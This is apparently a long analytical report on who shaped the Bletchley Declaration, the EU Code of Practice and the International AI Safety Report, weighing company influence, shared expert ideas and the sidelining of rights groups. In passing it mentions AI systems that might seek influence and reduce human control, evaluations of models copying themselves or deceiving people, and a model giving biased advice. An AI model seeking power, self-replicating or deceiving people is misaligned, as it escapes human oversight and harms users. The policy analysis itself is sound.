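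Shared ideas can also lead to very different attitudes towards the companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces a violent attack to the same writing about AI doom that inspired Altman to found OpenAI. AI safety insiders condemned the attack. Siméon Campos, one of the field's less extreme members, publicly criticised Anthropic for weakening its security standard. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with safety experts, reported more disagreement among them than the interviewer had expected.

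Career ties are also a poor guide to loyalty. One of Wei's interviewees, an AI ethics researcher, recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

Experts' public criticism of labs is better evidence against the argument from money than against the argument from shared ideas, because an expert can attack a lab for missing its own safety threshold without questioning whether the lab should be setting thresholds. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities may have lost some of the strengths of academia. Outside scrutiny might be one of those strengths.

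Telling whether experts were captured by companies or persuaded by the same facts requires cases where the evidence and the companies' interests conflict. For example, if a company changed its position for its own convenience while the evidence stayed the same, a captured expert would follow the company and a persuaded one would not. Anthropic's decision to stop covering insider threats comes close to such a case. The final EU Code still requires protection against insiders, so its drafters did not follow Anthropic on that point. However, this is only one clause, and Anthropic may also have had technical reasons for its decision.

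A better test would give the question to competent people with no ties to the field, such as aviation safety engineers and product liability lawyers. They would have to choose their own evidence because, according to the argument from shared ideas, the bias enters when experts decide what counts as evidence. If they also proposed capability thresholds and company safety frameworks, the experts' recommendations probably came from the facts. If they proposed licences or compensation funds instead, the recommendations probably came more from the experts' background.

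### What the drafts and accounts should show

The argument from shared ideas is the hardest to test with documents. It could be right even if no drafter had a financial conflict of interest and the companies opposed every draft, because the drafters would have settled on the basic approach before they started writing.

| Suspected link | What the drafts should show | What funding records should show | What would count against it |
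|---|---|---|---|
| Money and careers | Wording gets softer after comments from labs with ties to the drafters, without pressure from the Commission | The drafters with the closest ties wrote the softest passages | Those drafters defended the strictest measures |
| Shared ideas | The first draft already resembles company safety frameworks | No clear pattern, since drafters with independent salaries write much the same things | A first draft full of duties that no company's policy contained |
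| Barriers to rivals | Costly duties reach small firms and open models | Leading labs or their investors paid the groups that proposed those duties | Exemptions for small firms grow, and the leading labs oppose the costly duties |

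## The case that rights-focused groups were displaced

AI companies and safety experts both contributed to the texts, but trade unions, digital-rights organisations, people subject to automated decisions and much of the Global South mostly did not. People who hold the third view think this absence matters more than whether companies or experts had more influence. They say the participants worked on the dangers they already knew about and left discrimination and surveillance to others.

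### What the groups asked for

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The organisers were the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, and two campaign groups, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The TUC published the full text. Supporters included union confederations such as America's AFL-CIO, human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Liberty, and technology bodies such as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

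The letter called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks. It described harms already happening: algorithms that get people fired, lenders that profile applicants by postcode, and police forces that use discredited software to predict crime. The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed. They argued that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and did not ask Sunak to ignore extreme risks.

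The letter is good evidence that many groups felt shut out, but it does little to show that safety experts were the reason. It criticised the government and the companies that build frontier systems, and didn't mention safety nonprofits. Others did make that connection, including The Citizens, which blamed the summit's interest in far-off dangers on the UK Taskforce's ties to technology companies and effective altruism.

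Some rights groups did get into the summit. On the first day, 12 of the invited organisations and researchers signed their own statement, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Its demands were more specific than the letter's. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws against AI harms, require independent testing by law, give injured people a means of redress and let regulators impose sanctions. They also wanted researchers to study AI systems where people use them, not only in laboratories.

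The signatories repeated Ian Hogarth's complaint that companies were marking their own homework. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so rights groups and at least one catastrophic-risk group agreed that companies needed independent testers. Most of the signatories' other demands were for laws, which a two-day summit could not have passed.

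### Who was at Bletchley

The government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and related organisations. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list includes no trade union. It also omits Amnesty, Liberty, Privacy International and Access Now, all of which had signed the open letter, but includes two other signatories, AI Now and Mozilla.

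Safety groups did not obviously outnumber rights groups. The Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute attended. So did the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Mozilla Foundation. This sorting is rough, and most of the 46 organisations were universities or general research institutes that fit neither description. The clearest gap was organisations that can speak for large numbers of people, such as unions and consumer groups.

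The Global South was better represented at Bletchley by its governments than by its civil society. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* counted nine countries there, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, that belonged to none of the main existing groups on AI (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). But only two of the 46 academic and civil society bodies, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba, came from Africa or Latin America.

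CSIS also reported that most civil society organisations in town for the summit met at the British Library instead because they had not been invited. AI Now's director, Amba Kak, attended the summit on both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak warned ministers and company executives about a few firms' control of data, computing power and capital, a subject the official agenda barely touched. She then said there were "woefully few civil society voices" in the room.

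### How the subject decided the seats

Rights groups say their exclusion begins when a host chooses the subject of a meeting, well before the invitations go out. The subject determines whose knowledge seems relevant, and the host then gives seats to the people who have it, so trade unions can be left out even if nobody dislikes them.

In its introduction to the event, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government said the summit would concentrate on two risks from frontier AI: misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. The government thought existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with bias, discrimination and mass automation.

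Eight weeks before the summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) had warned against this kind of definition in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They sorted AI harms into accidents, misuse, harms in the supply chain (such as poor labour practices) and changes to the structure of society (such as concentrated economic power). They said a definition based on extreme risks would exclude every existing AI system. They also pointed out that there was no agreed test for whether a model is "frontier", and that an old system can do new damage when someone uses it in a new setting.

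How AI safety is defined affects whose expertise is relevant. A union official seems to have little to offer on whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, but clearly has relevant expertise on what happens when software hires and fires people. An essay from the Edinburgh Futures Institute argued that no field had ever learned more about a tool's safety by taking a narrower view of the expertise it needed.

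Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, defended the choice of companies by saying that the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk", Tech Monitor reported.

The government consulted more widely only after it had published the summit's objectives. Another of its documents, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), counts 24 events and records participants' worries about bias, jobs, disinformation and autonomous weapons, but the summit's focus did not change. Some outsiders had more influence on the preparations. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that staff at the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank Cuéllar then led, had worked with British officials behind the scenes. They had argued for an international panel of experts and for testing models before release, and had advised on a possible AI institute. All three were among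 the summit's results. This is Carnegie's own account of its importance, but it suggests the preparations mattered more than the two days at Bletchley. Carnegie is a general foreign-policy think tank, so early access was not limited to specialists in AI catastrophe.

Rights had some place on the summit's agenda. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who also signed the invited groups' statement, chaired one of the first day's eight discussions, which was about AI's effects on society. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), her discussion group concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", borrowing the word "existential" from the safety camp.

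The summit's formal results followed the original subject more closely. In the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, the countries called human rights, bias and privacy critically important and welcomed work on them in existing forums, but focused their own agenda on frontier risk. On the second day, the government used a separate invitation list for a session between like-minded countries and leading AI developers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the resulting understanding between governments and companies.

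Rights groups therefore lost out mainly when the government chose the summit's subject, and again when it settled the results. Between those two stages, a few of them were invited and had a chance to speak. Inviting 20 more would have made the summit more representative, but probably wouldn't have changed the declaration much.

"Displaced" may also be the wrong word, since Bletchley was a new forum where no group had a seat to lose. Rights-focused groups could still have lost political attention they would otherwise have had, but that is harder to measure.

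### The government's defence

Clifford and a senior official, Emran Mian, answered the criticism before MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit. The transcript is in the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

They argued for a narrow subject because time was short. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as the existing ones, with abilities nobody could predict. The government wanted to hold a small meeting of about 100 people before that happened. I think this is a reasonable argument. Clifford said the declaration had to stay fairly high-level to get China's signature, even on the subject Britain chose. The participants might have agreed on very little if the meeting had also covered policing, copyright and employment.

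The government also argued that no other forum dealt with extreme risks. Clifford said that AI had already been on the agendas of the G7, the OECD and the UN, but that no earlier international meeting had been about AI safety. Rights bodies, by contrast, had other forums. The government pointed to work at the OECD and the Council of Europe, which focuses mainly on human rights. Both organisations and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, also attended the Bletchley summit.

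Mian called the division between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential risk "massively oversold". Mian said the published list contained both kinds of group and that companies also worked on bias. Clifford agreed that bias was a safety risk and described a summit demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class.

The claim that other processes would cover present harms looked weakest in Britain. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pointed out that the government's standard for disclosing public bodies' use of algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in more than a year. Mian accepted the standard needed more work, but noted the data protection regulator was already taking enforcement action over AI.

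Rights groups can also fairly reply that the Council of Europe could discuss discrimination, but the heads of the leading AI companies were at Bletchley. Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that the summit had succeeded partly by "getting the companies in the room". Nine developers agreed there to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Rights groups got no similar promise about discrimination, although the demonstration Clifford described suggests testers could have looked for it.

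That access had limits. Clifford told the MPs that the companies could, in theory, abandon the agreement the next day. Groups that saw little value in voluntary promises lost little by missing this one, but they did lose the chance to question the people making it.

### Paris and New Delhi

Later summit hosts changed both the topic and the guest list, which allows a rough test of the displacement argument. The attendance figures below come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), and most of the detail on civil society's role comes from *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026).

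| Summit | Main subjects | Participants | Role of civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | About 100 | A limited number of invited groups |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and global governance | Over 1,000 | Places on a steering committee and in working groups, but restricted entry to the main event |
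| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, national sovereignty and development | 600,000 recorded | Official sessions and side events, but no entry on the day of the prime minister's speech |

Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported that the future of work had its own stream at the Paris summit, so a central concern of the unions was now on the official programme. Rights groups were still unhappy with their part in it. Before the summit, Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025) called civil society's participation in the main agenda "wholly inadequate".

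Rights-focused groups liked the Paris statement's wording better than its substance. In *AI Action Summit*, Access Now said the statement's commitments on human rights, transparency and the environment were well intentioned, but found no tangible action behind them. The people most worried about advanced AI were disappointed too. According to Euronews (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Paris a "missed opportunity", the same words the open letter had used about Bletchley.

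The New Delhi summit was the first of the series held in the Global South and the first that people could attend without an invitation. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration as a set of voluntary principles under seven headings, including wider access to AI resources. Hickok and colleagues wrote that many people welcomed this focus, but that the declaration fell short on human rights and had no way to track whether anyone kept their commitments. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital-rights group, called the gap between the declaration and what Global South organisations had discussed at parallel events "evident and alarming".

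Amnesty International was harsher in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026). It accused India of using AI for mass surveillance and said that strong engagement with civil society had been "woefully absent from the start". The Global South and rights groups had seemed to be excluded together at Bletchley, but in New Delhi a Global South government hosted the summit and rights groups were among its critics.

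Amnesty and many of its allies want binding law, so any voluntary declaration was likely to disappoint them. Their verdict on a declaration is a poor guide to whether its wording improved slightly. Hickok and colleagues offer a more useful measure with their "participation paradox," in which civil society groups get more invitations to speak but still have little say over agendas and decisions.

The later summits also weaken the claim that safety experts kept rights groups out. Alanoca and Okolo describe Paris and New Delhi as a move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. By 2026, safety researchers and AI ethics groups were both meeting at events outside the main programme. If the experts had been the main obstacle, rights groups should have gained influence over the texts as the experts lost it, but there is little sign that they did. Other things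 also changed, including the hosts and the American government, so this is not a clean test. But host governments controlled the agenda at all three summits. The EU Code is a better test of whether experts displaced rights groups, because experts wrote its drafts.

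## Did the UK Taskforce's staffing shape the Bletchley texts?

The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, called the UK Taskforce "the group driving the summit agenda" at Bletchley. If that is right, the Taskforce members' backgrounds should be visible in the summit's two main texts, the Bletchley Declaration and the discussion paper on frontier AI's abilities and risks that the British government published a week before the summit. The government named no author for either, so the evidence is mostly dates, staff lists and wording.

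### Which came first, the subject or the staff?

The dates don't fit The Citizens' account very well. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British summit to 2018, when a House of Lords committee proposed one on the ethical use of AI. The idea came back in May 2023, when the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, discussed how severe the existential risk from AI was, and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing it. Sunak announced the summit in June.

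The government originally set up the Taskforce with £100 million to give Britain its own AI capabilities and to get reliable models into wide use. In June 2023 it turned the Taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had publicly warned against a race to build human-level AI, to lead it. Nearly all the publicly named recruits joined after that, so they can't have chosen the summit's subject. More likely, Sunak's choice of subject determined whom the Taskforce hired.

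At least two people were involved earlier. Nitarshan Rajkumar joined the technology department in April, and Hogarth credited him with real influence over its work on frontier safety. Matt Clifford, later Sunak's representative for the summit, helped design the Taskforce that spring, according to the profile *Matt Clifford*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that later became a Taskforce partner, may also have helped make the subject respectable. The three company heads signed its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in the same month that they met Sunak.

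In May 2023 the companies could tell the prime minister their views themselves, so they did not need experts to do it for them. Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history at GovAI, whose co-founder Jade Leung later joined the Taskforce, so they are close to these events. But they credited the summit to company heads rather than to people like themselves, which makes this part of their account easier to believe.

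### Who worked for the Taskforce

In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, published in September 2023, Hogarth named seven members of its advisory board. Three were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capital investor. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were the only AI researchers. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and the vice-chair, Clifford, an investor.

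Security officials outnumbered AI researchers on the board. This matters because the Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The director of GCHQ would worry about cyber-attacks whether or not any board member had ties to effective altruism.

The research staff came from a narrower range of places. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme before the summit. Other recruits had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind or one of three organisations that focus on the safety of advanced AI: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. Hogarth mentioned no recruit from a rights organisation or trade union.

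The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report named two well-known recruits. Leung had led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, had run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. But Hogarth announced both on 30 October, two days before the summit and several days after the discussion paper came out. Unless they had started work well before then, neither could have had much say in the texts.

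By then the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, which fall into four rough groups.

| Partners | Main work |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research | Severe risks from advanced AI, including models that deceive people or copy themselves |
| RAND, Gryphon Scientific, Trail of Bits | National security, biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Advai, Faculty | Commercial AI testing and development |
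| Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined | New ways of governing technology; tools that give researchers access to data and models |

Safety organisations were the largest group but still a minority. The Collective Intelligence Project lent the Taskforce both its founders to develop tests of models' social effects. Heidy Khlaaf, who specialises in systems whose failure can kill people, led the work at Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. She had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, while at OpenAI. Ties to a lab often accompany a preoccupation with AI catastrophe, but the two are distinct.

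These counts are weak evidence of who had influence, because one close partner can matter more than several distant ones. Hogarth expected to work closely with ARC Evals before the summit.

### What The Citizens found

The Citizens blamed the summit's subject on technology companies and effective altruism, and based this on the ties of four people.

| Person | Claim | Support for it | Still unproved |
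|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017, while advising Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director, saw it give OpenAI $30 million | The Taskforce confirmed the OpenAI job. The Citizens links to the funder's own page on the grant, which has a section disclosing relationships | Whether Christiano kept a financial interest in OpenAI |
| Matt Clifford | DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in his firm, Entrepreneur First | The Taskforce confirmed his role at the firm. The Citizens links to a press report on the 2017 investment | The size of their stakes, and any effect on his work for Sunak |
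| Yoshua Bengio | His institute, Mila, received $10 million from Google in three grants from 2016. He also advises ServiceNow, which bought a company he co-founded | The Citizens links to Mila's own announcements and a ServiceNow page | Whether Google's money paid for Bengio's own research |
| David Krueger | Received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism | The Citizens lists five grants but links to no record of them | The sums, and what the money paid for |

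The sums of money are less well supported than the job histories, and Krueger's are the weakest. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, the published version of the investigation, described the grants as money that Krueger had "personally received". Research grants usually pay for students, staff and computers, and neither version gives the terms of these grants.

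OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had promised to give the government early access to their models. The Citizens also reversed this important point, writing that the companies would receive early access to models through their work with the Taskforce. The promised access still makes for a close relationship, but a government would need it to check the companies' claims.

Byline Times asked the technology department whether Christiano still had a stake in OpenAI and how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice. The department did not reply. This leaves open whether Christiano had a stake, but it is not evidence that he did.

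The Citizens passed over the three security officials and the doctor on the advisory board, who do not fit its explanation. But it was fair to ask why the government had not chosen researchers with a different outlook on AI. Neither of the two AI researchers on the board was known mainly for work on discrimination or other present harms. The Citizens did not connect any of the four people to a passage in either text.

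### The demonstrations and the institute

The staff clearly influenced the summit's programme. Taskforce researchers opened the first day with 10-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Apollo Research had been helping the Taskforce understand loss of control. The demonstrations may have changed how ministers talked about AI at Bletchley, but came too late to change the Declaration, which the government published the same day.

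The influence on the AI Safety Institute, which replaced the Taskforce, was greater still. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) listed four areas the institute would test: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. Its tests of autonomous systems would examine whether models could copy themselves or deceive people. ARC Evals and Apollo Research were already studying much the same questions.

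By then Krueger had returned to academic work, and Hogarth and Chowdhury had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating". Two new research directors arrived. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days, took over the work on societal impacts. Chowdhury had come to work on that subject, and Summerfield had closer ties to a lab than she did. Leung stayed, and is now the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to GovAI's page *Jade Leung*.

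The experts did not get everything they wanted. Before the summit, Apollo Research's *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce* urged the government to turn the Taskforce into a regulator in stages, with powers to inspect models and eventually to license developers. It also proposed a legal duty for ministers to respond to the Taskforce's advice. Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and the AI Safety Institute began by testing models that companies had agreed to share.

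### Who wrote the discussion paper?

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* lists no author. The government thanked eight outside reviewers, who "only provided comments for consideration", and said the paper was not a statement of its policy.

Two of the eight reviewers, Bengio and Christiano, were on the Taskforce's advisory board. Three worked for AI companies at the time: William Isaac at Google DeepMind, Sara Hooker at Cohere and Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face. The others were Alexander Babuta, who studies AI and security, John McDermid, a safety engineer, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has often written with Sayash Kapoor, the sceptic on the Safety Report's writing team. The reviewers therefore included company staff, but people who doubted the most dramatic predictions were also represented.

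Taskforce researchers probably wrote at least some of the paper, since they were the department's main source of expertise on frontier models, but this is an inference. Hogarth later mentioned the paper as part of the effort to base the summit on evidence and credited it to the government as a whole. It came out with two companion papers from other parts of the state. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one drew on intelligence assessments and the Government Office for Science wrote the other.

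The paper's 279 footnotes are a better guide to its writers, who knew the safety field's literature well, including essays that seldom appear in government documents. The footnotes cite Holden Karnofsky, then a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, on when human-level AI might arrive, and Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" on how people might gradually lose control. Four refer to ARC Evals' research on AI agents. But there are also three citations of Abeba Birhane on bias and two of an article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, which argues that talk of human extinction distracts from real harm.

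The paper's contents are just as mixed. It covers misuse and loss of control at length but also has sections on bias, jobs and false information. It warns that a few companies could dominate the market and mentions concerns about regulatory capture in a footnote. People trying to protect the leading labs would have had little reason to include any of this, though the paper was not binding, so including it did the labs no harm.

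The wording does support the argument from shared ideas on one point. The writers suggested that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", meaning the system does something its developers did not intend. This framing turns a question about rights into a problem that a lab's safety team could try to solve. It also leaves out cases where the developer or the customer is content with a discriminatory result. The experts' outlook may therefore have affected how the paper treated present harms, even though the paper did not exclude them.

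The department could settle most of this by publishing a list of who drafted each section, together with the reviewers' comments.

### How the Declaration changed

Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former G7 negotiator for Britain, led the talks on the Bletchley Declaration for Sunak. Clifford sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, which gave the Taskforce a direct link to the talks. But his background was in investment, and the department had a separate summit team. Both that team and the Taskforce took part in discussions with more than 30 countries.

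The negotiators did most of their work before the Bletchley summit. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted a draft dated 16 October and reported that officials wanted to settle the wording by 25 October. The quoted parts of the draft can be compared with the final text from the UK government.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final Declaration |
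|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
| What loss of control means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| The most powerful systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
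| Measures for evaluating models | "clear" | "appropriate" |
| Whether AI has to be safe | "must" | "should" |

The negotiators kept catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control and testing, which made up most of the safety experts' agenda. But nearly every change made the language milder, and the negotiators removed the most distinctive idea, that AI systems might seek power for themselves.

That idea is also the best evidence of a link between the two texts. The discussion paper describes AI systems that "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", almost the same words as the draft Declaration. The government published the paper nine days after the date on the draft, so whoever wrote the draft had probably already seen the paper or worked with its writers. The paper calls this danger controversial and hotly disputed, but the passage of the draft that Milligan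 and Deutsch quoted has no such caveat.

Safety advocates noticed that the final declaration did not mention an AI takeover, though they may not have known why. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, pointed out the omission and rated the wording "maybe B+". The draft from two weeks earlier had come much closer to mentioning a takeover. The negotiators dropped the safety field's most alarming claim but kept some of its vocabulary, including the word "alignment".

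It is unclear who asked for the cut. The European Commission probably did not, because Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted any agreed approach to cover advanced systems and loss of control. The subject therefore had support in Brussels, where the Taskforce had no staff. China may have asked for it, since Clifford told MPs that the text had to stay fairly general for China to sign it, but he did not say that China had objected to this clause. Britain could also have softened its own draft.

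Other parts of the Declaration have little to do with the experts. Its support for "pro-innovation" regulation repeats a British government slogan from 2021. Its references to the digital divide and to helping developing countries build AI capacity match the interests of signatories such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The Declaration mentions existing international forums five times, apparently to reassure governments that did not want a new British-led process to replace them.

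The long list that includes human rights, fairness, bias and privacy is harder to trace. Fortune (2023) called it "broad strokes" but said it acknowledged people's worries about AI's immediate effects. Rights groups may have helped get it included, through the government's consultation or other countries. British officials could also have taken much of it from the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which Britain had helped develop and which already called for fair, transparent and accountable AI. Milligan and Deutsch quoted only parts of the draft, so the list may have been there from the start.

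The Declaration does not mention the concentration of market power, although the discussion paper has a section on it. On that subject, the discussion paper, which carries the experts' names, was closer to the rights groups' concerns than the Declaration that governments negotiated.

The drafts between 16 October and 1 November, with each country's comments, would show who removed the clause about AI seeking influence and who asked for the passage on rights. Earlier drafts matter more for judging the Taskforce, because they could show who first wrote the sentences on catastrophic harm and loss of control. The employment history of the Taskforce's researchers is directly relevant to the Declaration if they supplied those sentences, but The Citizens investigated the wrong people if Clifford's summit team or the security officials wrote them first.

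## How far did the authors share careers and funders?

The Citizens picked out four people with ties to companies or effective altruism and left out colleagues who had none. Official lists of contributors allow a fairer count because they also include the academics, civil servants and sceptics who worked on the same texts.

### People who worked on more than one text

The roles below come mostly from the European Commission's biographies of the EU Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, and from the contributor list that Bengio and colleagues published with the second Safety Report.

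| Person | Around Bletchley | Safety Report | EU Code | Other international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce adviser; reviewed the discussion paper | Chair, both editions | Chair, technical safeguards | EU and UN scientific panels |
| Marietje Schaake | Chaired a summit discussion | Senior adviser, 2026 | Chair, companies' internal governance | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI |
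| Daniel Privitera | None known | Lead writer, first edition; helped plan the second | Vice-chair, technical safeguards | None known |
| Rishi Bommasani | None known | Writer, 2026 | Vice-chair, transparency | None known |
| Nuria Oliver | None known | Spain's nominee to the advisory panel | Co-chair, transparency | None known |
| Markus Anderljung | None known | Informal reviewer, 2026 | Vice-chair, internal governance | EU scientific panel |
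| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser to the technology secretary | None known | Vice-chair, technical safeguards | None known |
| Alexander Zacherl | Helped to build the AI Safety Institute | None known | Vice-chair, risk assessment | None known |
| John McDermid | Reviewed the discussion paper | Senior adviser, 2026 | None known | None known |
| Arvind Narayanan | Reviewed the discussion paper | Senior adviser, 2026 | None known | None known |

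Only four of the ten helped write two texts: Bengio, Privitera, Bommasani and Schaake. Schaake's second was the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*. Most of the others wrote one text and advised on another, or only gave advice. Rajkumar worked in the department responsible for the Bletchley texts, but the government has not named their drafters. Zacherl is known to have worked on only one text, and is in the table because the institute he helped build also runs part of the Safety Report's secretariat.

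Narayanan's place in the table suggests that a closed circle of believers did not write everything. He regularly writes with the sceptic Sayash Kapoor, yet governments or their chosen chairs twice asked for his advice.

The closest ties were in the EU Code's working group on technical safeguards, which Bengio chaired. One vice-chair, Privitera, had been lead writer of the report that Bengio chaired. The other, Rajkumar, had been a researcher at Mila, Bengio's institute, and had co-founded the British institute that Bengio advised. The Commission said it had selected the chairs for expertise and independence, while also considering geography and gender. All three could meet those criteria and still be unlikely to bring views that were new to the others.

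Some of these people now advise on enforcement. The European Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise on how to evaluate models. The Commission's membership list includes four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs (Anderljung, Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) and at least ten people who wrote, advised on or informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models.

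Besides helping to lead the Safety Report, Bengio co-chairs the UN's new 40-member scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to complement that panel. The panel is more open to companies than the Safety Report's writing team. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists current employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### Where the EU Code's authors had worked

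Going by the Commission's biographies, Zacherl was the only one of the 13 who had worked for one of the best-known labs. Whether any of the others had worked for an AI company, a government AI institute or a catastrophic-risk nonprofit depends partly on how those categories are defined.

| Past or present work | Clear cases | Arguable cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Zacherl (DeepMind) | Oliver (Microsoft Research) |
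| Government AI institute | Zacherl and Rajkumar (UK) | Bengio (advisory board of the UK institute); Oliver (board of Spain's AI supervisory agency) |
| Catastrophic-risk nonprofit | Bengio (LawZero, from June 2025) | Anderljung (GovAI); Privitera (KIRA Center, an AI policy group in Berlin) |

Three of the 13 people are clear cases, and another three are arguable. Five of these six were among the nine experts who wrote the safety chapter. The remaining seven people were mostly academics, including two copyright specialists.

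The company count is uncertain because short biographies may omit employers, as Oliver's did. The Commission mentioned her industry experience without naming an employer, while Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV* (2025) lists Microsoft Research, Telefónica and Vodafone. Microsoft now develops general-purpose models, but a past research job there is a weak reason to expect sympathy for today's labs.

These numbers fit the claim that people from the British AI institute and from nonprofits concerned with advanced AI had a large share in the EU Code's safety chapter. They don't support the broader claim that former lab employees wrote the Code. People from the institute and the nonprofits may have close ties to the labs without ever having worked for them, so their funding matters.

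### Who decides the wording of the Safety Report

The Safety Report has many contributors, but the chair has most of the formal power. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on content, including wording. Britain drew up these rules for the first report and still had them on its website in July 2025, while Bengio was preparing the second.

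The 2026 edition names 33 writers under Bengio. Fourteen listed a university as their affiliation. Nine worked for nonprofits or research groups that focus on advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, GovAI, Epoch AI and Forethought. None listed an AI company, but the list shows only current affiliations, so readers can't use it to find out who used to work for one.

The writers sent early drafts to specialists in each subject. They then sent a combined draft to the country-nominated panel, 24 senior advisers, and the company and civil society reviewers.

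Under the rules, when panel members disagree about the text, the chair and secretariat look for a consensus. If they can't find one, the chair decides, and any member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. Companies, civil society groups and even the writers don't have this right.

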